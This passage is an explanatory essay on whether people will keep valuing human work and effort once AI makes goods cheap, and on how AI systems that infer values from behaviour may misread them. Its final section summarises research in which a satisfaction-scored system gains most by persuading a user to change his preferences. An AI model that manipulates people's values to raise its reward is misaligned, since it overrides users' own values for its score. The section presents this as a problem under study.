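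Falling costs therefore do not by themselves make scarce things more valuable. Song shows that when everyone is alike, the outcome depends on how quickly people tire of the automated good. If doubling the amount they have cuts the value of one more unit by more than half, they spend less on the automated good in total, and the rent on the fixed good rises. If the value falls by less than half, the rent falls.

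This makes Imas's conclusion conditional but doesn't refute it. Song's formula leaves out the effect Imas relies on most, because it assumes people split what they have left between the fixed good and everything else in the same proportion however rich they are. It also treats the automated good as usable by only one person at a time, which fits a robot-built chair better than a digital picture that anyone can copy. The supply of human work is not quite fixed either, since people can retrain as potters. The supply of land is fixed, so landlords may collect much of the money that cheap goods free up.

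### Whether the preference is strong enough

Even a mild taste for human work could in theory sustain a large human sector. Forethought illustrates this with a person whose well-being is

10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human work they consume. Machines can contribute up to 10 points and people at most 1. Suppose that everyone has one unit of human work, and that prices reflect the value of one more unit of each. With one unit of machine-made goods per person, human work accounts for 9% of spending. With five units the share is 52%, and with ten it is 99%, because the machine-made goods have become so plentiful that one more is worth almost nothing. Income matters too. In the five-unit case, a household with less than about 38% of the average budget would buy no human work at all, whereas a very rich one would spend about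 five sixths of its budget on it.

Trammell doubts that this will happen, mainly because technology also creates new things to buy. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell says that since the Dark Ages the rich have probably spent a larger share of their income on human performers than the poor have. Societies have become hundreds of times richer since then, yet the share of income spent on performers is close to zero. All of the arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of the American economy. On this view, a billionaire's handmade suits and private chefs show what people buy when they become richer than their neighbours, which may differ from what everyone will buy when technology makes them all richer.

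Imas instead thinks artisans declined because most families were still poor enough to need the cheaper factory shirt, and that people may return to human-made goods once they have plenty of everything else. Both accounts fit the past, but they differ on whether AI will keep inventing goods that people want more than another person's work.

Going to a concert takes an evening as well as money. Trammell argues that if machines offer a far better way to spend that evening, people might turn down the human concert even if it were free.

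The small premiums in the experiments, and the lack of a clear one for games, also count against Imas's argument, because human makers have higher costs to cover. If a machine-made mug costs $5 and a potter has to charge $15 for a similar one, a 17% premium, the highest for handmade goods, covers only 85 cents of the $10 difference. If the price of the machine-made mug falls to 50 cents, the buyer must be willing to pay thirty times as much for the potter's.

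Imas could answer that the premium should be measured in dollars rather than as a percentage, and that it may grow as people get richer. A family with plenty of money and few other needs might readily pay $10 extra for a mug. None of the experiments involved such people, and few offered anything as personal as teaching or nursing. The measured premiums are therefore a poor guide to a very rich society, but they give no reason to expect a large human sector in one.

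### Scarcity on purpose

Sellers can also restrict supply. In July 2026 De Beers announced that it would stop production at its Venetia mine in South Africa for more than two years, according to Randall. That may support the price of mined diamonds, but De Beers cannot stop laboratories from growing more diamonds.

Artists have more control because they decide which copies count as genuine. *Artificial Authenticity* (Adler, 2023) describes a neon sculpture by the American artist Glenn Ligon that the Whitney Museum in New York wanted to borrow from the Tate in London. Changing the voltage would have been awkward, so the workshop that built the original made a new one, and the Whitney showed it as a loan from the Tate. The museum presumably destroyed it afterwards. A genuine Ligon has sold for nearly $4 million, but Adler notes that an identical sign from the same workshop would be worth only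 as much as any other neon sign.

Adler calls the rule that ties price to the artist's approval the "norm of authenticity" and considers it a fiction the market has agreed on. An experiment by the psychologist Ellen Winner and colleagues suggests that it is more than a market convention. According to Behavioral Scientist, participants thought less of a copy made by the artist's assistant than of an identical copy made by the artist, even though the artist had signed both and they would sell for the same amount.

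Non-fungible tokens (NFTs) are an extreme case of artificial scarcity. Each is an entry in a shared digital ledger that records who owns a particular item, often a picture. Anyone can still copy the picture, so only the entry is scarce. In March 2021 Christie's sold an NFT of a collage by the artist Beeple for $69.3 million. NFTs from the Bored Ape Yacht Club, a set of 10,000 cartoon apes, first sold for about $200 each that April. A year later the cheapest cost more than $400,000, but by the summer of 2023 the lowest price had fallen below $60,000. An NFT of the first message on Twitter sold for $2.9 million in March 2021, but when its owner tried to resell it in April 2022, the top bid was about $280.

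The number of apes never changed, so scarcity alone cannot explain either the rise or the fall in their price. Fewer people wanted one, and in Imas and Madarász's model exclusivity is worth less when fewer people want the item. But many buyers were speculating on a rising price, and the value of cryptocurrencies collapsed at the same time, so the episode is weak evidence about the pleasure of owning something exclusive.

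Artificial scarcity limits the supply of one item but not of its substitutes. The issuer of a token can promise never to make more than 10,000 cartoon apes, but nobody can stop other people from issuing 10,000 cartoon cats, which image generators can draw for almost nothing. Buyers then need some reason to want the apes in particular. An old painting has a history that no newcomer can reproduce, and a living artist may have followers who want work by that person, but a new set of cartoons starts without either.

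## The value of one's own effort when it is no longer needed

A potter who cannot sell pots can still enjoy making them. If people value their own effort apart from what anyone will pay for it, they may still value it when machines make the same goods cheaply. But effort may come to seem pointless once nobody needs it.

Nora walks for five hours to the top of a mountain that also has a cable car. At the summit she meets passengers who rode up in ten minutes and now see the same view. Walking was a mistake if she wanted only the view, but if she wanted something else, whether the cable car has spoiled it depends on what that was.

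### Bids for one's own work

People tend to put a higher price on things they have made themselves. Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012), in *The IKEA Effect*, named this tendency after the Swedish company whose furniture customers assemble at home. In their first experiment, 52 people at an American university either assembled a plain black storage box or inspected an identical one already assembled. They then bid for the box, with the price set by a random draw. The builders bid an average of 78 cents, and the others bid 48 cents.

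The second experiment, with 106 people, used origami frogs and cranes. Beginners bid 23 cents for the animals they had folded themselves. Other people bid 5 cents for the same crumpled animals and 27 cents for ones that experts had folded. A further 14 beginners expected the average student to bid about as much as they did, so they seem to have thought their work was worth the money.

In the third experiment, 118 people in pairs received small Lego sets. Some got a finished model, some built one, and some built one and then took it apart. Each person made sealed bids on their own set and their partner's, and the higher bidder on each set bought it for the amount they had bid.

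| What the bidder had done | Average bid for own set | Average bid for partner's set |
|---|---|---|
| Received a finished model | $0.32 | $0.26 |
| Built the model | $0.84 | $0.42 |
| Built the model and took it apart | $0.43 | $0.29 |

Only people who had built a model and left it assembled bid significantly more for their own set than for their partner's. People who took theirs apart had spent more time on it and handled the bricks more, so time and handling can't explain the higher bids. In a final experiment with 39 people, those who finished a storage box bid $1.46 for it, while those who had to stop two steps early bid $0.59. Norton and his colleagues concluded that working on a thing makes people love it only when the work succeeds.

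Part of the drop may occur because a heap of bricks or an unfinished box is worth less to anybody. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because taking the Lego model apart also reduced how much more people bid for their own set than for their partner's, from 42 cents to 14.

Later research supports the effect but casts doubt on effort as its cause. Pelled (2023), in *When labor leads to persuasion*, pooled 45 studies and found that making something raised its value to the maker by 0.57 standard deviations on average, or 0.38 after correcting for weak results that may have gone unpublished. The effect was larger in studies where making the object gave people a stronger sense of ownership, and Pelled suggests that effort may matter mainly because it triggers this sense. Sarstedt, Neubert and Barth (2017), in *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication*, also found that a feeling of ownership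 helps explain the higher bids.

If people value things because they feel that they own them, they may become attached to things that took them very little work. *Owning what one did not make* describes three ways people come to feel that something is theirs: they control it, get to know it well, or put something of themselves into it. Choosing and editing what an AI system produces can involve all three. Sharing the work does not necessarily prevent attachment either. In *The Influence of Collaboration and Culture on the IKEA Effect*, British and Indian children valued a toy monster they had built more than an identical one, whether they had built it alone or with someone else.

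All these people had made an object. Nora brings nothing down from the mountain, so we cannot tell from the IKEA effect whether she values the walk itself.

### Effort as a cost and as a reward

Psychologists have long held that when two options are equally rewarding, people and animals learn to choose the easier one. Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018) accept this in *The Effort Paradox* but gather evidence that effort also adds value. Many animals will work for food even when the same food is available without effort. Children rewarded for hard tasks later try harder at unrelated ones, apparently because effort itself has come to feel rewarding. Mountaineers say they value climbing because it is so hard.

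Effort could add value in two ways. It could make the result worth more, or it could be rewarding whatever the result. Inzlicht and colleagues put both into a formula, which for a single goal comes to

value of trying = chance of success × value of success + reward of the effort − cost of the effort.

Suppose the view is worth 10 points to Nora, the discomfort of the walk takes away 6 points, and the weather gives her an 80% chance of reaching the top on foot. The cable car is free and always runs, so riding it is worth 10 points. If effort is only a drawback, walking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 6 = 2 points and she should ride. The other rows of the table show what happens if arriving on foot makes the summit worth 22 points to her, or if the exertion is worth 12 points even when she has to turn back.

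| What effort does for Nora | Walking, 80% chance of success | Walking, 50% chance of success | Cable car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, it is only a cost | 2 | −1 | 10 |
| Makes the summit worth more | 11.6 | 5 | 10 |
| Is rewarding in itself | 14 | 11 | 10 |

On a clear day, the last two kinds of walker both go on foot rather than take the cable car. When storms might stop them from arriving, only the one who enjoys the exertion still sets out. The Lego and storage-box results fit the walker who cares about arriving, because the bids depended so much on success. Inzlicht and colleagues likewise find more evidence that effort raises the value of its results than that people value effort itself.

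Some people choose effort that earns them nothing. In *Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models*, a quarter of participants kept sorting numbers for no extra money. Some said they found the task interesting or did not want to sit idle, and some may have hoped to impress the experimenter. But in *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, participants strongly preferred the easier of two tasks, and only some ever chose the harder one. These differences between people seem quite stable. *Meaningfulness of Effort*, which draws on 3,323 people, treats the tendency to find meaning in hard work as a lasting personality trait. If so, some people would welcome a world that needs less effort, while others would feel they had lost something.

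People give more to charity when raising the money involves a five-mile run than when it involves a picnic. But they are less willing to join the run if they can see an effortless way to raise money for the same cause. Inzlicht and colleagues infer that effort feels meaningless when there is an obvious alternative that requires none. If that holds generally, the mere availability of AI could take the satisfaction out of many kinds of work, even for people who never use it.

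### Adding to what a machine has done

Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) came close to testing this in *When AI Does the Work*. In early 2025, they asked nationally representative samples of 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands to judge three slogans for a campaign to get people to drink more water. Everyone saw the same slogans, but half believed a marketing professional had written them and half believed AI-powered marketing software had. Participants rated how meaningful they found the task before and after judging the slogans, and at the end they could offer a slogan of their own.

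The AI label lowered ratings of how meaningful the task was by just under a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, a drop that was statistically significant only in the combined data from the two countries. The label also made people 3.4 percentage points less likely to offer a slogan. This was a relative fall of 13%, since only about a quarter of all participants offered one. The fall was about 4.5 percentage points in the Netherlands and close to zero in the United States, though the difference between the countries could be due to chance.

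Participants rated the slogans slightly lower when they thought AI had written them, and they trusted the software much less than the professional to write a good one. If anything, they had more reason to think the campaign needed their help, so the quality of the AI's slogans probably does not explain why they offered fewer of their own. They may have felt that a human contribution would be out of place, or they may have cared less about a campaign that had not bothered to hire a writer. The second explanation has nothing to do with the value of effort, and the experiment cannot rule it out.

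The result also seems to conflict with one from Abel and Johnson's short-story experiment. Among readers who copied out text to get the story's ending, those who thought AI had written the story copied about 19% more words. Nikolova and colleagues reply that only people who had agreed to do the work reached the copying stage. Readers also copied text to get something they wanted, whereas people who write a slogan do it for the campaign.

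People who direct AI seem to enjoy themselves more than people who only read its slogans, which is a rather passive job. In Conlon and Schwardmann's market for computer games, the amateur designers left the coding to an AI agent, yet 81% were at least moderately proud of their game and 88% had at least moderately enjoyed designing it. Nearly three quarters were willing to pay for a personal link to their game. Before starting, the designers were also willing to pay an average of 41 cents to design a game rather than skip the task, but this is weaker evidence of enjoyment because skipping meant giving up a payment that turned out to average 37 cents.

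Some of the designers also watched an AI design a game by itself, and came to expect that it would beat them. Their pride in the games they made afterwards fell by 0.14 standard deviations, and they would pay a little less to show those games on a public website. Neither their enjoyment nor the amount they would pay for a private link changed significantly. The falls are small and only just statistically significant, but they make sense together, because pride, especially in public, depends partly on how one's work compares with what else is available, while the pleasure of making something need not. Similarly, Nora might enjoy her walk as much as ever but mention it less at dinner, now that anyone can reach the summit in ten minutes.

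### Climbing as a game

The philosopher Bernard Suits argued that unnecessary effort can make sense. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Such a game has a goal that can be described without mentioning the rules, such as being at the top of a mountain. The rules forbid some of the more efficient ways to reach the goal, and the players accept them because they make the activity possible. Nora's walk is a game in this sense if she refuses the cable car for the sake of climbing. Before the cable car opened, walking was the only way up, so it was hard to tell whether she was playing or just taking the quickest route.

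The definition explains why an effortless alternative makes some efforts pointless but not others. People who run to raise money for a hospital want the money, and a picnic might raise as much. Nora wants to reach the top on foot, and the cable car offers no easier way to do that, because its passengers don't climb the mountain. For the same reason, chess was still worth playing after computers became better at it than people.

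Suits extended the idea to an imagined utopia in which machines supply any object as soon as someone thinks of it, nobody suffers from illness or conflict, and science has answered every question. A man called John Striver gets bored and starts building houses, although perfect ones are available at once. William Seeker works on scientific problems and refuses to look up the answers. By Suits's definition both are playing games, because both have turned down an easier way to reach their goal. He concluded that if people never had to do anything, their lives would consist of playing games.

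The book ends with a darker vision, in which the Strivers and Seekers learn that they have only been playing and decide that such lives are hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better than the machines' houses, and eventually they ban the machines. The human premium here is a delusion that makers adopt to feel useful. The experiments don't show that real buyers are deluded in this way, but the story shows why makers might overrate the demand for their work.

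In *Achievement* (2015), Gwen Bradford argues that difficulty is part of what makes an achievement good. She defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently brings about a result, and says that effort is what makes a process difficult. She thinks difficulty is valuable because people flourish by exercising the capacities most characteristic of human beings, which include the will as well as reason, and difficult things demand a great deal of will. A valuable result makes an achievement better, but an achievement can have value without one.

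On this account, Nora has achieved something by walking and the cable car's passengers have not, although they are all standing in the same place. The cable car does not lessen her achievement, because the path is as steep as it was before. This is perhaps the best case for thinking that effort has worth in itself. But that worth belongs to the life of the person who makes the effort. Nora's walk does not improve anyone else's view, and a potter's effort likewise gives a buyer no obvious reason to pay more for a pot.

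Critics may object that Bradford's theory rewards pointless hardship, since if difficulty is good, Nora should fill her rucksack with stones. A defender could accept that the stones add a little value but recommend a harder route instead, because carrying stones takes stamina but hardly any skill or judgement, while a harder route takes all three. Experts also pose a problem for the theory. A mountain guide may walk easily up the path that exhausts Nora, and it seems odd for the guide's ascent to be worth less because the guide is more skilled. One answer is to count the guide's years of training as part of the achievement.

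### When exercise has no use either

Nora could defend the walk more practically by saying that it keeps her fit and teaches her patience. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether such reasons would still hold if technology were vastly better. If machines did all the paid work, people would still have reasons to exercise, study and practise, because nobody else can do these things for them. Bostrom calls this *shallow redundancy*. In *deep redundancy*, people don't need effort even to improve themselves, because a pill makes them as fit as training would and a direct change to the brain gives them patience or a knowledge of French.

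This removes more of Nora's reasons for walking than the cable car did. Fitness, patience and the satisfaction she feels at the top are all results of the walk, and a drug could presumably supply the satisfaction as well. The remaining reasons are those in which the walk itself is part of what she wants.

Bostrom finds several things that could still fill a life. People could have pleasure and rich experiences, do things for their own sake, and adopt artificial purposes, as players do when they take up a game. They could also take purposes from other people and from traditions. Suppose Nora's grandfather asked his family to carry his ashes up the mountain on foot. Sending the ashes up in the cable car would not fulfill his request, so Nora has a reason to walk that she did not invent and that better technology does not weaken.

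Traditions and other people's wishes also address the worry that a person can drop an artificial purpose at will. When her knees begin to hurt, Nora can't cancel her grandfather's request the way she could cancel a rule against cable cars that she had set herself.

### Being needed

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the Irish legal scholar and philosopher John Danaher agrees that automation threatens to cut the link between what people do and what happens in the world. But he argues that people could flourish in a "utopia of games", a phrase he uses broadly enough to include craft and much of what people might do in virtual worlds. Such activities would still allow for skill, friendship, virtue and achievement, even if the results changed nothing outside the game.

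Many people will feel that their effort also matters because someone else needs it. Suppose Nora was a porter who carried food to a hut at the summit, and the guests would have gone hungry without her. Then a cable car opened. She can still carry the same load up the same path, with the same effort, skill and view, but the cable car now delivers the food whether she comes or not. If Nora feels that she has lost something, it is because nobody would be worse off now if she stayed at home.

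Bradford's theory can partly explain the loss, since feeding people makes an achievement better and Nora no longer feeds anyone who would otherwise go hungry. But this explanation concedes the objection, because if a valuable result adds to an achievement, a life of games lacks a kind of value that some working lives have, even if it has plenty of the other kinds.

A defender of games can reply that people are needed only when somebody has a problem. Nora would have to want the guests to depend on a tired woman with a rucksack in order to want her old job back. This is a good reason not to preserve hardship so that others can feel useful, but Nora may still have lost something. A doctor can be delighted that a disease has disappeared and still miss treating it.

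The defender can also point out that the line between games and needed work was never very sharp. The guests were hungry at the top of a mountain because they had chosen to climb it, so Nora's job depended on other people playing a game. The same is true of much ordinary work, such as coaching football, tuning pianos and making climbing boots. Games also create needs among the players. If Nora holds the rope for a friend on a cliff, the friend does need her, even though neither of them had to be there.

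A machine could also hold the rope, perhaps more safely. The friend still needs Nora only if the friend wants to climb with her, rather than just have a secure rope. The needs most likely to remain are therefore those for a particular person, such as a child's wish for her own mother to come on the walk. Similarly, people value a letter above an exact copy by someone else because they care who wrote it.

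Psychological evidence bears on this dispute only indirectly. *Effortful leisure is a source of meaning in everyday life* (Campbell, Depow and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies, with 2,569 people, on whether demanding hobbies could supply some of the purpose that people now get from work. The studies found that people do get meaning from such hobbies. That favours Danaher, but a hobby may feel meaningful partly because it is a change from a job, and most people today do not have to get all their purpose from hobbies.

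*Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self* is evidence against the idea that usefulness automatically makes effort feel worthwhile. Working hard seemed to make people value a reward more if it was for themselves, but not if it was for somebody else. However, earning money for another participant is a weak form of being needed, and the paper suggests repeating the study with friends and relatives. The slogan experiment gives the objection some support, since people were a little less willing to contribute when a machine had gone first, but it did not vary whether anybody depended on their help. A more direct test would give everyone the same difficult task and tell only some of them that another person will go without if they fail.

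Danaher makes a stronger case that a life of games can be good than that it would replace everything work provides. How much such a life would lack probably depends on who else is in it. Someone with children, friends and a choir could lose a job to a machine and still be needed, because those people want her in particular. A porter who lives alone may have been needed only by strangers who wanted their dinner, and they no longer need a porter now that the cable car brings it.

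## Inferring values from behaviour formed under scarcity

Before the cable car opened, nobody could have told from Nora's walks whether she liked walking or only wanted to be at the top. AI systems that learn what people want from their behaviour have the same problem telling whether people value skill and effort or only the results. People made nearly all their past choices about what to buy, praise or commission when good work took long hours. A system could predict all those choices correctly and still fail to predict what the same people would choose when good work takes seconds.

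### How a system learns from choices

Some goals are easy to give to a machine. In chess, a win can count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. But nobody knows how to write down a score for a well-scrambled egg. Rawat and Rust (2026) repeat this example in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of research in economics and computer science. Without a score, a machine might watch people cook and work out what they are aiming for.

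Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed methods for inferring values from behaviour in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system starts with a *reward function*, which scores each situation or action, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

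In a typical version, the designer first describes the situations a person can be in, the actions open to them and what each action leads to. The system guesses a reward function and calculates how someone with those rewards would act if they thought ahead. It compares this with what the person did, adjusts the guess to reduce the difference, and repeats the process. Because people aren't perfectly consistent, most current versions assume that they choose option *a* with probability

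P(a) = e^(V(a)/σ) / Σ e^(V(b)/σ)

Here V(a) is the total reward the person can expect from *a*, the sum covers every available option, and a larger σ means more random choices. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh factors such as distance, traffic, hills and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

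Chatbot developers often use comparisons instead. They show people two answers, ask which is better, and fit a score to each answer so that people usually prefer the one with the higher score. With two options and σ set to 1, the formula predicts that people will choose an answer 73% of the time if it scores one point more than the other. The developers then train the chatbot to give high-scoring answers.

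Economists estimate preferences in much the same way, often to predict what people will do in unprecedented conditions. Denmark has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that there is little data on how Danes would respond to a lower tax. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) used Danes' choices under the high tax to estimate what they want from a car, then calculated how they would respond to tax rates that nobody had tried. Predicting how people will respond to abundant good work similarly depends on estimating the right preferences.

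### Three buyers with the same history

Suppose that every work on sale has a quality *q* and took time *h* to make, and that *h* equals *q* in suitable units. Ada values a work at *q*. Bruno also cares about labour and values a work at 0.5*q* + 0.5*h*. As long as *h* equals *q*, both value every work at *q*, so they choose the same works, pay the same prices and, if the formula above is right, make careless choices equally often. Even a million purchases would not show which of them cares about labour.

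They then choose between AI work of quality 9 that took no time and human work of quality 6 that took 6 units of time. Ada values the AI work at 9 and the human work at 6, so she chooses the AI work. Bruno values the AI work at 4.5 and the human work at 6, so he chooses the human work.

Ada and Bruno are two of many possible buyers. A buyer who gives quality a weight of *w* and hours a weight of 1 − *w* values every old work at *wq* + (1 − *w*)*q*, which equals *q*, so the old purchases fit every weight from 0 to 1. But the buyer will take the AI work only if 9*w* is more than 6, which means *w* must be above two thirds. Looking for the simplest explanation doesn't help, because "this buyer wants quality" is no simpler than "this buyer wants hours".

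Celia cares about quality and about owning what others can't, and values a work at 0.5*q* + 0.5*e*, where *e* is its exclusivity. Good work used to be rare as well as slow to make, so suppose *e* also equalled *q*. Celia's old purchases then match Ada's and Bruno's. The table shows what each of them would choose from three new pairs of works, with the values they put on the chosen work and the rejected one.

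| Choice on offer | Ada | Bruno | Celia |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI work that anyone can have (q 9, h 0, e 0) or exclusive human work (q 6, h 6, e 6) | AI, 9 to 6 | Human, 6 to 4.5 | Human, 6 to 4.5 |
| One-off AI work (q 9, h 0, e 9) or exclusive human work (q 6, h 6, e 6) | AI, 9 to 6 | Human, 6 to 4.5 | AI, 9 to 6 |
| AI work that anyone can have (q 9, h 0, e 0) or human work that anyone can have (q 6, h 6, e 0) | AI, 9 to 6 | Human, 6 to 4.5 | AI, 4.5 to 3 |

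A choice between plentiful AI work and exclusive human work identifies Ada but doesn't distinguish Bruno from Celia. Either of the other choices would separate them, so two well-chosen tests are enough to tell all three buyers apart. Identifying a buyer who cared about the maker would require a further test, such as a choice between a friend's quick sketch and a picture that a stranger laboured over.

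The table also assumes that buyers know how good each work is. If Ada expected the AI work to have a quality of only 5, she would choose the human work, and her choice would look the same as Bruno's. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. If a model leaves out something that affects choices, it may attribute the effect to something else. A model with no term for exclusivity, for instance, could attribute Celia's choices to a love of hard work. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that an estimated reward can similarly include the effects of people's beliefs and of the limits on what they could do.

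### What behaviour leaves open

Ng and Russell knew that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, and they suggested rules of thumb for picking one. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that if two reward functions produce the same behaviour, no method that uses only records of that behaviour can tell which is right. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) found in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that even unlimited data can leave several reward functions that fit equally well, whether people demonstrate what they want or compare options. Asking Ada and Bruno to compare old paintings would therefore not show how their values differ, since they would agree about every pair.

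Much of the uncertainty concerns situations people have never faced. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that behaviour does not constrain the rewards for situations and actions that never occur in it. Hardly anybody used to buy excellent work that had taken no time to make, so past purchases are almost no guide to how much people value such work.

Behaviour can also leave open which step in a chain of events a person finds rewarding. Rawat and Rust explain that if a reward function *r* fits someone's behaviour, so does

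r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β · E[g(s′)] − g(s)

for any function *g*. Here *s* is the present situation, *a* is the action, *s′* is the situation that follows, β is the weight given to the future, and E is the average over what the action used to lead to. The formula moves reward from a result to the action that used to bring it about.

Suppose one potter gains 10 points from having a finished bowl and loses 3 from the day's work of making it. Another potter gains 7 points from the day's work itself and nothing from the bowl. Both gain 7 points by working instead of resting, so both work. (If future rewards count as much as present ones, the formula turns one potter's rewards into the other's when *g* is 10 for having a finished bowl and 0 otherwise.) Each workshop has a broken machine that one day starts producing perfect bowls at the press of a button. The potter who wants bowls presses the button,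 and the potter who likes the work keeps working by hand.

Some methods avoid this ambiguity only by assuming an answer. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2018) with a simulated four-legged ant. When the researchers disabled two of its legs, a program that had learned to imitate a walking ant failed completely, while one that had worked out the reward behind the walking developed a new way to crawl. But the proof that this method finds the true reward assumes, among other things, that the reward depends only on the situation and not on what the ant does. This is reasonable for an ant that just has to get somewhere, but for the potters it would rule out a love of the work before the system had seen any data. A designer could avoid this by treating "a bowl that took a day" and "a bowl that took a second" as different situations, but would first have to suspect that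 the difference matters.

Some predictions hold whichever of the possible reward functions is correct. Suppose an artist uses AI to make a picture with a quality of 9 in 4 units of time. Ada and Bruno both prefer it to the human work with a quality of 6, Ada by 9 to 6 and Bruno by 6.5 to 6. Rawat and Rust cite research that identifies whole classes of such predictions.

When predictions disagree, observing people in new circumstances can show which is right. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) ignore differences that are only a matter of units. For example, scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 describe the same preferences as 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. They prove that a researcher who can freely choose the environments in which to observe someone needs only a small number of them to remove the remaining ambiguity about that person's preferences. *Identifiability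 in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) finds that two environments are typically enough if they differ in the right way.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that a person's rewards could also be inferred by watching that person adapt to a changing environment, provided that the rewards stay the same. Cheap AI work is a change of this sort. People experienced an early version of it in the experiments with games and stories, and how people behave over the next decade could reveal much about their values that their earlier choices did not. But the mathematical results rest on three doubtful assumptions: that people have fully adapted to each environment, that their values stay fixed, and that they choose as the model requires.

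### A value or a mistake?

The theorems about new environments assume that people pursue their goals well, apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They model a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the rewards into actions and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions, and any reward function can explain them if it is paired with a suitable planner.

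A buyer may see that the AI work is better and still choose the human work. The buyer may value labour and be choosing well, or may value only quality and be following an old habit of treating time spent as a sign of quality. The buyer could even hate labour and have a strange compulsion to choose what they hate. Observing the buyer in more environments may not help, because a suitable bias can explain each new choice.

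Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some of the simplest explanations of a person's behaviour are absurd, so simplicity alone can't identify the right one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Once a program fully describes what someone does, it takes very little extra code to add that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way, or that the person wants exactly what they happen to do. A sensible explanation is also easy to reverse, by turning every reward into a penalty and assuming that the person seeks penalties. The sensible explanation itself has to specify how strong each bias is. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why such effects seem to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

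Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system cannot learn people's values from observation alone. It also needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. The shared assumptions easily rule out a buyer who hates labour but keeps choosing it. They help less in deciding whether a buyer values labour or has a bias, because people disagree about whether it makes sense to pay extra for it. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a similar case from 1974, when Slovic and Tversky found that participants disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about risky choices, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. A system that "corrects" people's taste for handwork as a bias adopts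 Moore's view over Korsgaard's without evidence.

### Reading values from other values

De Font-Reaulx is more optimistic because people's values are connected. We can be confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, even if we have never seen them near one, because we know that people value their health and that scorpions endanger it. A system that knew some of a person's values and beliefs could infer many others in this way, including values about events that have never happened.

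Ordinary reward functions hide these connections. They can record that a woman called Miriam values a flu vaccination and that she values being free of flu, but not that she values the vaccination as a means to avoid flu. De Font-Reaulx proposes that the value of an outcome *o* is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

where *r(o)* is what the outcome is worth for its own sake, and *Impact(o, x)* is how much it changes the expected value of each other thing *x* that the person cares about.

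Suppose a good bowl is worth 10 points to a buyer and a bad one nothing. Careful handwork raises the chance of a good bowl from 20% to 80%, so as a means it is worth 10 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 6 points. Once a machine also produces good bowls 80% of the time, handwork no longer improves the buyer's chances, and those 6 points disappear. If the buyer also valued handwork at 2 points for its own sake, those 2 points would remain. A system that represented this structure could predict the effect of abundance before observing it.

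But the system would first have to learn that the 8 points consist of 6 and 2. In Miriam's case, de Font-Reaulx assumes that a vaccination has no value for its own sake, and nobody is likely to object. Assuming the same about handwork would beg the question. His argument therefore works best for things valued only as a means to an end, such as the accuracy that people once paid watchmakers for, and least well for the values in dispute.

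People can also come to value a means as an end. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) suggests that people come to value certain kinds of situation for their own sake after being rewarded in them. If so, a child who grows up among well-made things that took a long time to make may come to love the labour itself. As an adult, they would value handwork for its own sake, even though the value began as a means to something else. A system that traced the value back to its origin and inferred that the adult cared only about quality would be wrong.

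### Values that change while a system learns them

Perhaps Ada and Bruno had no settled weights before AI work appeared. In *Premise one*, Nora Ammann (2023) argues that people often meet situations they could not have imagined, and only then form an attitude to them. On this view, forming the attitude is a real change in a person's values, because they could have formed a different one. Ammann's example is a child who hates violence, who might grow up to be a pacifist or decide that a strong state is the best protection against violence. Similarly, someone who has always admired skilled painters might come to see a masterpiece that AI produces instantly as a marvel or as an insult.

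The new situation may only bring out an attitude that each person already had. That is plausible for the scorpion, because the stranger's wish to stay healthy largely determines the answer. But an instant masterpiece serves some of a person's values and conflicts with others, so their eventual opinion may depend on which examples they meet first, what their friends say, and the AI systems they use.

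*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) studies this last possibility. Most methods for aligning AI with human preferences treat the preferences as fixed. If a system can change them, these methods may reward it for doing so. Suppose a system supplies Bruno with pictures and earns a score equal to his satisfaction. Human work brings him 6 points and AI work 4.5. But if the system can gradually persuade him to stop caring about the hours that go into a picture, AI work will bring him 9, so the system gets its highest score by persuading him.

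Whether this would be good for Bruno depends on which of his values we use to judge it. He ends up with 4.5 points by his original values, when he could have had 6, and with 9 by his later ones. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to define alignment for people whose preferences change. Each either tended to allow influence people would not want or was too cautious, and the researchers suggest the problem may have no straightforward solution. A system so cautious that it never affected anyone's taste could not introduce Bruno to a kind of music he would come to love.

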